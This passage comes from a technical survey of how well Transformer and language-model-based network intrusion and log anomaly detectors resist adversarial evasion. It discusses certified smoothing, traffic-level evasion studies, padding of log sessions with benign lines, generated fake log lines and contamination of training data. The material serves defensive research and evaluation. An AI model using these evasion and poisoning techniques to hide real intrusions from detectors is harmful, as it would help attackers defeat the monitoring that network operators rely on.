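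For a fairer comparison, Li fine-tuned separate models on noise in every field and tested them with the same kind of noise. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 with σ = 0.25. "Mismatched" means the model was trained with noise in only the controllable fields but tested with noise in every field.

| Dataset and model | Controllable fields, 2 copies | All fields, mismatched | All fields, matched, 2 copies | Controllable fields, 4 copies | All fields, matched, 4 copies |
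|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 76% | 4% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 68% | 22% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 82% | 33% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3-8B | 4% | 5% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | 10% | 9% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

With two copies, Li's method leads on CIC-IDS-2018 by 19 points with LLaMA3-8B and 4 with Qwen3-8B. Li advises caution about differences below four or five points, so the Qwen3-8B lead may be due to chance. On HIKARI-2021, the fairly trained baseline beats Li's method by 17 points with LLaMA3-8B and nearly ties with it on Qwen3-8B. On RT-IoT2022, it wins by 63 and 50 points. If each method uses the number of copies that suited it better, Li's method leads by 19 and 6 points on CIC-IDS-2018 and by 9 with both models on RT-IoT2022, but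 still trails by 11 with LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021.

Li also checked whether the gain came from choosing the controllable fields or merely from adding noise to fewer fields. Li first took the models trained with noise in the controllable fields and added noise to random sets of the same number of fields. Over ten random sets, Li's method led by 26 and 30 points on CIC-IDS-2018. But this comparison has the same mismatch, because the random sets contained many fields that had no noise during training.

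A better check used the models trained with noise in every field, so neither choice of fields put noise where there had been none in training. Average certified accuracy over the six model-dataset pairs was 70% with noise in the controllable fields and 72% with noise in random ones. With this training, choosing the controllable fields did not raise certified accuracy. They are still worth choosing because the guarantee covers the fields that received noise, and a guarantee for a random set would be little use against a sender who could change other fields.

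### Which changes fall inside the radius

The budget ε in Li's attacks limits the change to each field, while R limits the straight-line distance the whole record moves. An attacker who changes n fields by ε each moves the record by ε√n. Covering ε = 0.05 therefore requires a radius of 0.05√14, or 0.187, for the 14 controllable fields in CIC-IDS-2018, and 0.05√25, or 0.25, for the 25 in HIKARI-2021. Both are well below the maximum radius of 0.456, but many records have smaller radii or wrong labels. Certified accuracy at these radii was 69% and 55% for the two models on CIC-IDS-2018, and 65% and 100% on HIKARI-2021. On RT-IoT2022, with four noisy copies in training, it was about 65% for both models.

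Covering ε = 0.15 would require a radius of 0.56 on CIC-IDS-2018 and 0.75 on HIKARI-2021, but no record can reach either with σ = 0.25 and 200 copies. More noise allows larger radii. At σ = 0.50, the maximum is 0.913, and LLaMA3-8B's median radius on CIC-IDS-2018, excluding abstentions, was 0.762. At σ = 1.00, the median rose to 0.958, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 fell from 79% to 67%.

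Yes-or-no flags are harder to cover. Five of the 14 controllable fields in CIC-IDS-2018 are control flags, and switching one from 0 to 1 moves the record by 1.0. That is more than twice the maximum radius at σ = 0.25 and also exceeds the maximum at σ = 0.50. At σ = 1.00 the maximum is 1.826, enough to cover one flipped flag, but the median is 0.958, so most of LLaMA3-8B's guarantees on this dataset still fell short. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.15 cannot flip a flag, which is why Li calls the guarantee conservative for flags, but a real sender has no such limit. Changing the protocol field in RT-IoT2022, which has three possible values 0.5 apart, is also outside the guarantee at σ = 0.25.

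Like Li's attacks, the guarantee assumes that every field outside the controllable set stays the same. If a longer wait between packets also raises the flow's average gap, the theorem no longer applies, although the detector may still label the record correctly.

This assumption is especially important for Qwen3-8B's perfect score on HIKARI-2021. With noise in the 25 controllable fields, its certified accuracy stayed at 100% even at σ = 1.00, where the noise is as large as a field's whole range and must destroy most of the information in it. With noise in all 82 fields, its score fell to 33%. The model probably relied almost entirely on the other 57 fields. If so, its label is safe from changes to the controllable fields because it hardly depends on them, but it could be very sensitive to indirect changes in the rest.

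Adding noise to every field gives a guarantee that covers all of them, but the radius needed to cover a given change per field grows with the number of fields. For a change of 0.05 in each of HIKARI-2021's 82 fields, the radius must be 0.453. At σ = 0.25, a record can reach that radius only if all 200 noisy copies receive the same label. Li also tried noise of 0.25 in the controllable fields and 0.05 in the others. Certified accuracy changed by at most two points, so a little protection for the other fields might have little effect on it. However, Li did not calculate a guarantee for those fields.

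The units are also uncertain. Li describes the fields as standardised, but the argument about flags treats them as running from 0 to 1, as they do in the companion study. If Li did standardise the data, a change of 0.05 would be at most 2.5% of a field's range, because a field's standard deviation is never more than half its range. The guarantees would then cover at most half the change that the companion study allows at ε = 0.05, and flipping a flag would move the record by at least 2.

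### Model calls and abstentions

Each guarantee takes 220 model calls, 20 to choose the candidate label and 200 to measure its support. Certifying a million flow records a day would take 220 million calls, or about 2,500 a second. Li needed one to two hours on a single high-end graphics card to test one model on one dataset at three noise levels. That is very roughly 10 to 30 calls a second, so a million records a day might need 100 such cards. Li concludes that the method cannot run in real time and suggests using it offline, where a developer could certify a sample of records to compare detectors before installing one.

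Tree models take much less compute to run. Li smoothed XGBoost and LightGBM without training them on noisy records, and their certified accuracy ranged from 37% to 80% when the noise was in the controllable fields. On CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021, both tree models did better than either language model with ordinary fine-tuning. It is unclear whether a language model has any advantage over a tree model once both have been trained on noisy records.

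Abstentions are also a problem. Even the 8% rate for LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 would leave 80,000 of a day's million records undecided. At one minute each, an analyst would need more than 1,300 hours to review them. If the software treated abstentions as alarms, they would outnumber the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier base-rate example by eight to one. If it treated them as benign, an attacker could evade detection just by making the detector abstain. The software could pass these records to a second detector, but the system would then also have that detector's weaknesses.

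The rate could be higher still on a working network, because nearly all real traffic is benign, whereas Li's test set has equal numbers of records from each class. On CIC-IDS-2018, average certified accuracy for the three attack classes was 82% with LLaMA3-8B and 73% with Qwen3-8B. The overall figures were 76% and 68%, so certified accuracy for benign traffic must have been only about 59% and 51%. The remaining benign records got a false alarm, an abstention or a guarantee with too small a radius. This estimate rests on 40 benign records, but if results on a real network were similar, the detector would be unusable without a much higher threshold for raising alarms.

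An attacker can also cause abstentions without leaving the guaranteed radius. Within that radius, the theorem ensures that the original label keeps its majority, but the majority can become too narrow for 200 copies to confirm. Take a record with p = 0.966 and a radius of 0.456. In the worst case, moving it by 0.40 reduces p to about 0.59. On average, 118 of the 200 copies would then get the original label, fewer than the 123 the program requires, so the program would usually abstain. Certified accuracy therefore does not measure how often a detector under attack would give an operator a usable answer.

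### Guarantees for changes to packets

Li's work follows earlier attempts to certify traffic classifiers. *BARS* notes that a flow's duration and its packet count have different meanings and distributions, so adding equal noise to every field is unsuitable. It learns how much noise to add to each field, which gives each field its own radius. In tests on three traffic analysers, none of them a Transformer, this produced tighter guarantees than standard smoothing. The framework's "Distribution Transformer" is a function that reshapes the noise and is unrelated to attention.

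A radius in a table of features is still an awkward way to describe how a sender changes traffic. Inserting one dummy packet shifts every later packet in the sequence, so a classifier that uses the sequence or the raw bytes may receive a very different input after a minor change to the traffic. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed the noise in *CertTA* around such changes. Their method generates copies of a flow by randomly lengthening packets, adding delays and inserting dummy packets, and derives a guarantee for combinations of these changes.

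Yan and colleagues tested their defence on six traffic classifiers and two datasets. Two of the classifiers, YaTC and TrafficFormer, are Transformers that use raw bytes, so the results are more direct evidence about Transformers than the work on BARS. They report significantly stronger guarantees than existing methods, including BARS, with minimal loss of performance on unaltered traffic. They also combined the certified classifiers with anomaly detectors, which are more likely to flag the large changes that fall outside the guarantee. This addresses the main weakness of any fixed radius, but it depends on the anomaly detector recognising those changes without raising too many false alarms.

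CertTA does not show whether language-model detectors can have similar guarantees, because YaTC and TrafficFormer take bytes directly rather than a written description of the flow. The method also requires many noisy copies of each flow, and a language model would need a lot of compute to process each one.

### Removing the changes with a second model

Input purification uses a separate model, trained to remove adversarial changes from a record before it reaches the detector. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. The purifier adds some noise to the incoming record to mask the attacker's changes, then removes noise step by step to recover a plausible record. Developers can train the purifier independently and add it to an existing system without retraining the detector.

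Purification uses noise, as randomized smoothing does, but a purified record comes with no guarantee of its own. The purifier might also remove evidence of the attack as well as the adversarial change, particularly if it has learned mostly from benign traffic. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, a July 2026 survey, still describes purification as a "potential direction" for intrusion detection and cites studies from other fields that question how reliably researchers have evaluated it. No published study seems to have tested purification with a Transformer-based intrusion detector. A language-model detector would be a demanding case, because even small errors in the purified numbers would change the text of the prompt.

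## Tests that change real traffic

Let t be some attack traffic, E the detector's own software for turning traffic into a record of features, and C the classifier that labels the record. In a feature-table test, researchers edit the record directly, looking for any record near E(t) that C labels benign. In a traffic test, they edit the traffic itself, looking for altered traffic t′ that obeys the network's rules, still carries out the attack and produces a record E(t′) that C labels benign.

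This search is harder because E, which turns packets into records, has no inverse. An attacker may know a record that would fool the classifier but not which packets would produce it, and often no packets can. Success in a traffic test is therefore stronger evidence of a practical weakness, but few of these tests have targeted Transformers.

### How researchers check the altered traffic

Some researchers restrict the search to valid traffic. In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki (2024) write the network's rules as logical formulas and use a solver, a program that finds values satisfying all of them. One rule is that a computer cannot acknowledge a packet before the other end has sent it. Other formulas restrict the attacker to changes possible from a given position in the network. *NetGuise* (2026), a framework for testing classifiers that label encrypted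 traffic early in a connection, also enforces limits on packet size, bandwidth and delay.

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) separates the features that a sender can set from those calculated from them. For example, if a flow lasts longer with the same number of packets, its packet rate must fall. This avoids the contradictory records that Li's tests could produce. Debicha and colleagues attacked conventional machine-learning detectors for connected devices, none of which was a Transformer.

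Passing the traffic through the detector's own feature extraction can undo an attack. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal traffic and raises an alarm when its reproduction is poor. The attack changed the detector's score while the altered data stayed in memory. When the researchers saved the data as a capture file and read it back, the score returned almost to its original value. A capture file records times in order and in whole microseconds, which erased much of the attack's change. The target was not a Transformer, but a Transformer that uses the same file would also receive the rounded times.

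The third condition, that the attack still works, takes the most effort to check. In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) replayed original and altered traffic on simulated networks and compared each attack's outcome, amount of malicious activity and duration. In one case, malware had scanned a local network and found eight devices, so the altered traffic had to do the same. The outcome was unchanged for all six kinds of attack tested. Some attacks took longer, and floods sent less traffic per second, but both effects stayed within the limits set in advance.

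Jin and Apostolaki use rules, written as formulas, instead of a replay. A voice call with long delays might fool a classifier, but nobody could use it, so the rules can exclude it. Rules are much easier to apply to thousands of flows, but somebody has to think of every way a change could make the traffic unusable.

### Kitsune and the value of knowing the features

Han and colleagues' study was an early attempt to meet all three conditions without access to the classifier. Their main target was Kitsune, a detector built from many small autoencoders. They also tested five other classifiers, including decision trees and a small neural network, and two feature extractors, one for packets and one for flows. None of the targets was a Transformer or inspected packet contents.

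The attacker trained a substitute model and received no feedback from the detector. Han and colleagues varied how many of Kitsune's features the attacker knew. The table shows the share of malicious traffic that was originally detected but then escaped detection.

| Attack traffic | All features known | Half known | None known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 99.4% | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (malformed inputs) | 98.7% | 98.6% | 82.7% |
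| Port scan | 97.7% | 72.7% | 35.6% |
| SSDP flood | 78.5% | 68.8% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9% | 41.2% | 33.1% |

The average escape rate falls from 84% when the attacker knows all the features to 56% when the attacker knows none. Han and colleagues prefer to measure how far the detector's anomaly score drops, which usually depends less on what the attacker knows. But an operator gets an alarm only if the score passes the threshold, so the escape rate is the more useful measure.

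The distributed flood was the hardest attack to disguise. Its features started so far from those of benign traffic that the permitted changes could not bring most of it below the threshold. A perturbation budget in a feature table restricts evasion in a similar way, but here the limit applies to delay and extra traffic, which are a burden to a real attacker.

The choice of features also made a large difference. When Kitsune's autoencoders used packet features, 99% of the previously detected botnet traffic escaped, compared with 39% when they used flow features. But for a support vector machine, a conventional classifier, the rate was 40% with packet features and 85% with flow features. A developer therefore cannot assume that one set of features will be safer with every model.

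### Success under later constraints

Attack success rates vary widely across later studies that require realistic traffic. Jin and Apostolaki report a median of 35% across three network-classification tasks, with several models for each. Their attacker had complete knowledge of the model, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the modest rate.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, report that their method, NetMasquerade, achieved over 96.65% success against six detectors, including methods described as robust. That figure matches the average of the individual rates, which ranged from 92% for Kitsune to 99%. None of the six detectors was a Transformer. Liu and colleagues checked whether two kinds of flood attack still worked by comparing their sending rates before and after the changes, which is less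 direct than measuring the effect on a target. They found little difference in the rates.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, assumed a much weaker attacker with no access to the detector, no feedback from it and no model of benign traffic. Their attack exploited the way industrial detectors group traffic into time windows, and they tested it on a random forest, XGBoost and a small neural network. Detection got worse for flows with enough packets but hardly changed for other kinds of attack traffic. An attack that could query the detector succeeded more often but needed many queries for each window. They did not test a Transformer, but one that used the same windowed statistics would also depend on how packets fall into windows.

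An attacker on a live connection also has to act before seeing the rest of the traffic. *NetGuise*'s main tests give the attacker the whole window of traffic in advance, while a separate set gives only what has already passed. The first setting helps find a classifier's limits but overstates what a live sender can know. The study found that robustness also depended on how similar the original traffic was to the class it had to imitate, on operating conditions and on whether the defender adapted. A single success rate is therefore a poor summary of how vulnerable a detector is.

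### Transformers that read packets

ET-BERT's developers left its resistance to such attacks to future work. Models like it need their own tests because they use different parts of the traffic. According to *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025), ET-BERT uses only the contents of a flow's first five packets, while YaTC uses both headers and contents. A third Transformer, netFound, also uses timing and byte totals, and takes in up to 60 packets. A change to flow statistics might evade Kitsune but leave ET-BERT's input unchanged. Changing bytes without changing packet sizes or timing could have the opposite effect.

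In *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis*, Lin, Meng and colleagues (2025; a different Lin) altered bytes in the inputs of three pre-trained Transformers, ET-BERT, TrafficFormer and TraGe, using CIC-EVSE, a dataset from electric-vehicle chargers. The models were more sensitive to changes in the bytes that mattered most to their decisions than to random changes. Lin and colleagues' own model, which uses convolution instead of attention, was about as sensitive, so attention does not seem to have been the main cause of the sensitivity. They report no check that the altered packets remained valid or that any attack still worked, so the experiment falls between a feature-table test and a traffic test.

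The study also shows how much such models can depend on addresses. The macro-F1 of Pcap-Encoder, another pre-trained Transformer, fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when the researchers blanked out the addresses. Lin and colleagues found that keeping addresses inflates scores and that randomising them at test time causes a substantial drop.

*Adversarial Pre-Padding* (2025) comes closer to a traffic test because it targets pre-trained Transformers and requires packets to remain deliverable. It reports that earlier ways of disguising traffic had limited effect on these models, and proposes a method designed for them. The limited effect of the earlier methods is weak evidence that the models are robust, since those methods were designed for other targets. Requiring packets to be deliverable also doesn't ensure that the attack still works, because a packet can reach its destination and do nothing there.

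One of Jin and Apostolaki's tests gives the clearest figures for a Transformer under realistic constraints. The classifier had to recognise real-time applications such as online games, and the attacker knew the model and controlled the computers at the ends of the connection. The attack succeeded 99.80% of the time against a Transformer, 94.25% against a convolutional network and 81.12% against a simple neural network. The Transformer and the convolutional network take sequences of packet sizes, directions and times, while the simple network normally takes summary statistics. This difference in inputs could explain much of the gap between the simple network's rate and the other two.

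This result shows that attention alone does not protect a traffic classifier. It does not give a success rate for intrusion detection, where the disguised traffic must still carry out the attack. The results for Kitsune and other conventional detectors also apply only partly to Transformers. Altered traffic that is valid and keeps its function will remain so when a Transformer replaces the classifier, and a Transformer that uses the same features will receive the same altered record. But researchers still have to measure whether the Transformer labels that record benign. In Han and colleagues' tests, escape rates ranged from 31% to 85% across six classifiers, even with the same flow features and botnet traffic.

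No published test of a language-model detector seems to have altered working attack traffic, extracted a new flow record from it and given that record to the model. Such a test would remove the fractional packet counts that may have inflated Li's success rates, but it could also allow changes larger than Li's budgets.

### Defences and their costs

Han and colleagues compared three defences on Kitsune. Adversarial training had a limited and unstable effect, and ordinary feature selection did better in some cases. Removing the 20% of features that the attack exploited most easily worked best, cutting the escape rate by more than half in most cases. But they found those features by simulating their own attack, so a different attack might exploit the features that remained.

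In the tests, the defences changed F1 by no more than 5%, but a change that small could still mean many more false alarms. The botnet test set had 8,079 malicious packets and 1,921 benign ones. Kitsune's precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.92 imply that it raised alarms on about 8% of the benign packets. If a defence lowered F1 from 0.95 to 0.90 entirely by reducing precision, the detector would raise alarms on about half of the benign packets.

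Jin and Apostolaki had more success with adversarial training because they trained on realistic traffic. Their training improved robustness by 52.7% without reducing accuracy, and it also helped against attackers with abilities it had not covered. Training on impossible records lowered accuracy and did little for robustness. Simply adding more data did not help much either. For the Transformer, ordinary synthetic traffic was 99% less effective than the realistic adversarial traffic. These findings cast doubt on adversarial training that makes unrestricted changes to feature tables, as several of the Transformer studies did.

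In *RepTC* (2026), which develops efficient traffic classifiers for small devices, training on altered traffic substantially improved robustness but lowered macro-F1 on unaltered traffic. It is unclear whether those classifiers, or the ones in *NetGuise*, included a Transformer. Lin and colleagues trained ET-BERT, TrafficFormer and TraGe on altered bytes and kept macro-F1 above 0.84 at every level of change they tested. They trained and tested on the same kind of changes, so this result may not extend to other attacks.

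Bunzel and Siwakoti left the autoencoder unchanged and added two detectors for signs of tampering. The first raised 2 false alarms on 39,058 unaltered windows of traffic and the second raised 1 on 1,342, equivalent to about 50 and 750 per million. The second detector's true false-alarm rate could be higher, because they set its threshold at a level that 1% of unaltered windows exceeded, which would mean 10,000 false alarms per million on similar traffic. The unaltered windows also seem to include attacks, so these are not purely rates for benign traffic.

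The first detector caught 99.7% of altered windows overall but only 24% and 28% of those from two kinds of attack on a smart bulb. Its test used the in-memory versions of the windows, which lost their disguise when saved as capture files. The second detector caught 98.6% in the saved files, but the original autoencoder might have caught much of that traffic on its own. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker did not know about either detector. Both detectors use windows of 235 packets by default, so a device sending one packet a second would take almost four minutes to fill one.

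Debicha and colleagues also use a second model to recognise adversarial traffic, and report that it catches most of this traffic. How much this helps an operator depends on how many extra false alarms the second model adds, as with Bunzel and Siwakoti's detectors.

Liu and colleagues tested BARS, a certified defence, on two of their six detectors. They found that NetMasquerade still succeeded at a high rate because its changes moved the features beyond the certified radius. They suggest basing guarantees on changes to traffic, as Yan and colleagues do in CertTA, but did not test a defence of this kind.

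Such guarantees would also delay each decision. Lin and colleagues measured 45.5 milliseconds for one TraGe decision on eight processor cores and 4.8 milliseconds on a graphics card. Li's smoothing method needs 220 calls per decision. Run one after another at TraGe's speed, these would take about ten seconds on the processor or one second on the graphics card. Batching them would reduce the delay.

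## Tests on models that learn normal log sequences

An intruder leaves traces in a computer's logs as well as in network traffic. Detectors such as LogBERT learn only from normal logs, so an attacker may try to get past them by making a session look normal, for example by surrounding one suspicious event with many routine ones. Few researchers have tested this on Transformers. Others have altered logs at random to imitate software updates or lost messages, which is a weaker test because random changes aren't designed to fool the detector.

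### From surprising events to an alarm

The model estimates how likely each event is, given the events around it. An event's anomaly score can be −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. An event with a probability of 0.82 scores 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.0025 scores 6.0. The program combines the scores of all the events in a session and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold.

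The way it combines them matters a great deal. In this invented example, every routine event scores 0.2 and the suspicious one scores 6.0.

| Session | Average | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 routine events | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 9 routine events, 1 suspicious | 0.78 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 29 routine events, 1 suspicious | 0.39 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| 50 routine events | 0.20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the average catches the suspicious event among nine routine ones but misses it among 29, because the extra events dilute its score. A sum with a threshold of 5 catches it both times, because more events can only increase the sum. But the sum also raises a false alarm on the last session just because it is long. Using the highest score avoids both problems, though it would miss an attack made up of many slightly unusual events. In a real Transformer, unlike in this simple example, each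 added event also changes the context and therefore the scores of the others.

*ContraLog* (Dietz, Klede and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging scores with taking the highest score on real logs. Its Transformer predicts a vector for each hidden message and scores the message by how far its real vector is from the prediction. A second score measures how far a message is from the nearest one in the normal training data, regardless of context. On the BlueGene/L logs (BGL), taking the highest of the second scores gave an F1 of 97.3%, while averaging them gave 92.3%. On HDFS, the choice made almost no difference.

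The second score also covers a case that predicting hidden messages can miss. If a session consists of one message repeated many times, the model can infer the hidden copy from the others, even if that message never appeared in training.

ContraLog combines all the averages and highest scores and sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the results for normal sessions, so about 5% of normal sessions should cause false alarms. On an HDFS test set with equal numbers of normal and anomalous sessions, precision was 94% and recall 75%. In the full dataset only 2.9% of sessions are anomalous, and at that rate the detector's precision would be about 32%.

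LogBERT counts badly predicted events instead of averaging scores, so routine events with low scores would not lower the count. But it checks only a share of the events and flags a sequence only when the anomalies exceed a set number, so it can still miss a single suspicious event.

*From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, which scores each event by how far its Transformer-generated vector is from those of benign events, then averages only the top 10% of scores in a 30-minute window. With the invented scores, lowering the average to 0.39 would take 299 routine events alongside the suspicious one, instead of 29.

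### Generated log lines and dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Steverson, Mullin and Ahiskali (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning Cyber Defenses Using Log Data*, tested whether it also makes a log detector harder to fool. They trained six small Transformers, which differed only in their level of dropout, on a day of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), whose network produced 4 to 8 million log lines a day. Each model predicted every word in a line from the words before it, and the line's anomaly score was the sum of the prediction losses. The models therefore learned what a normal line contains, but not the order in which lines normally appear.

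Steverson and colleagues then trained a separate recurrent network against each detector to generate fake log lines. Each network used its detector's scores as feedback to learn which lines would score low.

| Dropout | Area under the ROC curve: simulated attacks against other lines | Area under the ROC curve: generated lines against real lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.991 | 0.165 |
| 10% | 0.992 | 0.272 |
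| 30% | 0.992 | 0.329 |
| 50% | 0.990 | 0.277 |
| 70% | 0.987 | 0.422 |
| 90% | 0.933 | 0.680 |

The middle column shows how well each detector caught attacks that a red team carried out on the network. The last column shows how well each detector distinguished generated lines from real ones after the generator's training, where guessing would give 0.5. The detector without dropout gave a generated line a higher anomaly score than a real one only 16.5% of the time, so it usually rated generated lines as more normal than real ones. Before the generators learned from the detectors' scores, the values in the last column were above 0.99 for all six.

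Robustness mostly rose with dropout, and Steverson and colleagues conclude that only the 90% level was effective. Calling even that level effective seems too generous. If the scores of real and generated lines followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.680 would catch only about 5% of the generated lines at a 1% false-positive rate. Each generator was also trained for the same 100,000 steps, so a longer attack might have succeeded against the 90% detector too.

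Dropout made evasion harder but was not a practical defence, partly because it made the detector much worse at ranking red-team lines above other lines. With no dropout, an average of 0.9% of other lines scored higher than a given red-team line. With 90% dropout, 6.7% did. On a day with 6 million log lines, that is an increase from about 54,000 lines to about 400,000.

The attacker in this study had no access to the detector's training data or internal workings, but could get anomaly scores from a stolen copy or from the live system. The stolen copy is more plausible, because training the generator required tens of millions of scores. The attacker could also write whole log lines, including ones about events that never happened. A fake record of an ordinary login may get a low anomaly score, but it does not hide a real intrusion. Steverson and colleagues mention that a generator could be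 made to keep certain details, such as a particular user name, but they did not test this.

### Benign padding and contaminated training data

*NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tested dilution directly. Its detector is only partly a Transformer. It rewrites each log message as a short sentence, which a small pretrained Transformer called MiniLM turns into a vector. The detector then averages the vectors in a session, and a set of decision trees classifies the result. The trees learn from labelled normal and anomalous sessions, rather than from normal logs alone.

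The average gives more weight to messages with rare words, which slows the dilution of a suspicious message by routine ones but does not prevent it. If a suspicious message has five times the weight of a routine one, it contributes 36% of the average in a session with nine routine messages and 15% in a session with 29. With equal weights, its share would fall from 10% to about 3%.

When the researchers lengthened anomalous HDFS sessions by 50% with benign lines, recall fell from 100% to 93.5%. At that rate, the detector would miss about 219 of the 3,368 anomalous sessions in the test set. Recall on BGL stayed above 92%. The false-positive rate hardly changed, as expected when only anomalous sessions are padded. The padding added roughly nine lines to an average HDFS session, and an intruder who can trigger routine activity could add far more. Ndichu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging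 makes the design inherently vulnerable to flooding.

They also contaminated the text from which NLLog calculates its word weights, as an attacker might do before the operator retrains the detector. If an unusual word becomes common in that text, messages containing it lose weight. F1 fell only slightly, from 99.81% to 99.79% on HDFS and from 97.72% to 97.51% on BGL. The detector missed one more session on each dataset and raised three more false alarms on BGL. But the estimated probability of an anomaly changed substantially for some sessions, by as much as 0.78.

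The proposed defence is to calculate the weights from a clean period and then freeze them. In the test, this restored the original results exactly, which was almost inevitable because the weights and test sessions were the same as before the contamination. In practice, it is difficult to find a period that is certain to be clean. Frozen weights also become outdated as software updates introduce new words.

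Contamination can do much more damage when it affects the examples of normal behaviour. Dietz and colleagues mislabelled some anomalous HDFS sessions as normal before training ContraLog. F1 fell from 83% to 74% at 3% contamination and to 62% at 5%. Recall fell from 75% to 60%, and the published precision implies that false alarms rose from about 5% of normal sessions to 33%. The rise in false alarms is surprising, because treating anomalies as normal should mainly cause a detector to miss them. The labelling errors were random. An attacker who chose which activity to add to the training data might do more harm with less contamination.

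Sun and colleagues tested SHIELD by injecting fake events that made malicious programs and files resemble benign ones. Adding 1,000 fake events did not change the results. Adding 4,000 reduced the malicious items SHIELD identified from 15 to 14 and raised false positives from 0 to 3. However, SHIELD had missed 32 of the 47 malicious items before the attack. The attack was also designed for detectors that analyse a graph of how programs and files interact, whereas SHIELD's Transformer uses the text of each event. Because a large language model makes the final decision, the test does not show how well the Transformer alone would have resisted the attack.

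### Software updates and other ordinary changes

Logs change even without an attack. *LLM meets ML* (Hadadi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found developers eventually change 25–40% of the statements that write log messages. New users or equipment can also alter which messages appear and how often. Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián note that this log drift often leads to many false positives. They cite a benchmark in which models trained on logs from version 2 of Hadoop, a data-processing system, did not work well on logs from version 3.

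A detector that copes well with software updates may still be easy to evade. Updates change log messages without regard to the detector's score, and because unfamiliar messages usually score high, the typical result is a false positive. An attacker chooses changes that lower the score and so produce a false negative.

Ordinary changes in logs can also cause missed anomalies. When Dietz and colleagues retested LogBERT, they built its list of message templates from the training logs alone instead of the whole dataset. They also kept short sessions and tested only on later logs. LogBERT's F1 on BGL fell from 90% to 53%, mainly because its recall fell from 93% to 37%. DeepLog, the recurrent detector, instead lost precision on HDFS, falling from 92% to 39%. The retest changed several conditions at once, so new messages may not fully explain these drops.

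Rare but legitimate activity can cause false positives, as an update can. *LogNEO* (2026), which presents a detector based on the language model GPT-Neo, examines 50 of the detector's false positives on HDFS. Valid but unusual sequences, such as an emergency recovery of stored data, caused 62% of them. Another 28% occurred because the parser gave two different messages the same template.

LogNEO, like LogBERT, discards the values inside log messages. An attacker therefore cannot lower the score by changing a file name or address, but an attack that appears only in these values goes undetected. About 70% of the missed anomalies examined were visible only in such values, for example as an abnormal number of data blocks.

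Events can also go missing or arrive out of order because the recording system failed. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that one widely used set of security logs has gaps of up to 8.5 days and that about 7% of its timestamps are out of order. A detector that treated every gap as evidence of tampering would raise many false alarms on data like this.

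### Deleted, duplicated and reordered events

Dietz and colleagues altered 2,500 normal HDFS sessions and measured how ContraLog's anomaly scores changed. Deleting, duplicating or inserting a single message usually raised the score considerably. Moving a message by one position left most scores low, although a few rose sharply. Changing the word order within a message had little effect. Moving eight words raised the average score only from 0.0050 to 0.0082.

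These results suggest that careless padding could make an attack easier to detect. An extra routine message dilutes the average in NLLog, which ignores order and does not check whether the message belongs there. In ContraLog, the same message may be unexpected in its new context and raise the score. But the test altered only normal sessions, so it measured the risk of false alarms and not whether changes can lower the score of an anomalous session. An attacker would also look for the few changes that leave the score unchanged.

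The findings may also apply only to HDFS, where normal sessions follow a fairly fixed pattern. On BGL and Thunderbird, ContraLog's context scores alone gave F1 values of only 37% and 32%. Most anomalies in those two datasets involve individual messages that are unusual in any context, so the order of events matters much less.

Detectors trained on labelled anomalies seem to tolerate random changes better. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on labelled logs and added noise at rates of 5%, 15% and 25%. F1 stayed high at all three rates. Structural noise did less harm than noise in the logs' meaning or in the training labels. According to Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián, an earlier study by Hadadi's team also found that fine-tuned GPT-3 models still performed well after events were deleted, duplicated or reordered, while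 conventional methods did much worse.

This is likely because a model trained on labelled examples can look for the few messages that indicate a known anomaly and ignore the rest, whereas ContraLog treats any departure from normal logs as suspicious.

Hadadi and colleagues built FlexLog, which averages the predictions of three conventional classifiers and a fine-tuned language model to combine their strengths. On four datasets of changed logs, its F1 score was at least 1.2 points higher than that of the best alternative. FlexLog needs labelled anomalies. The changes in the logs represented new software, new conditions and unfamiliar attacks, not attempts to evade FlexLog.

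### What the attacker can write or remove

| Study | What someone adds or changes | What someone removes |
|---|---|---|
| Steverson and colleagues | An attacker writes whole log lines and receives their scores | Nothing |
| Ndichu and colleagues | An attacker adds benign lines, sets values such as file names, or contaminates the text behind the word weights | Nothing |
| Sun and colleagues | An attacker injects up to 4,000 fake events | Nothing |
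| Dietz and colleagues | Researchers duplicate, insert and move messages at random | Random messages and words |
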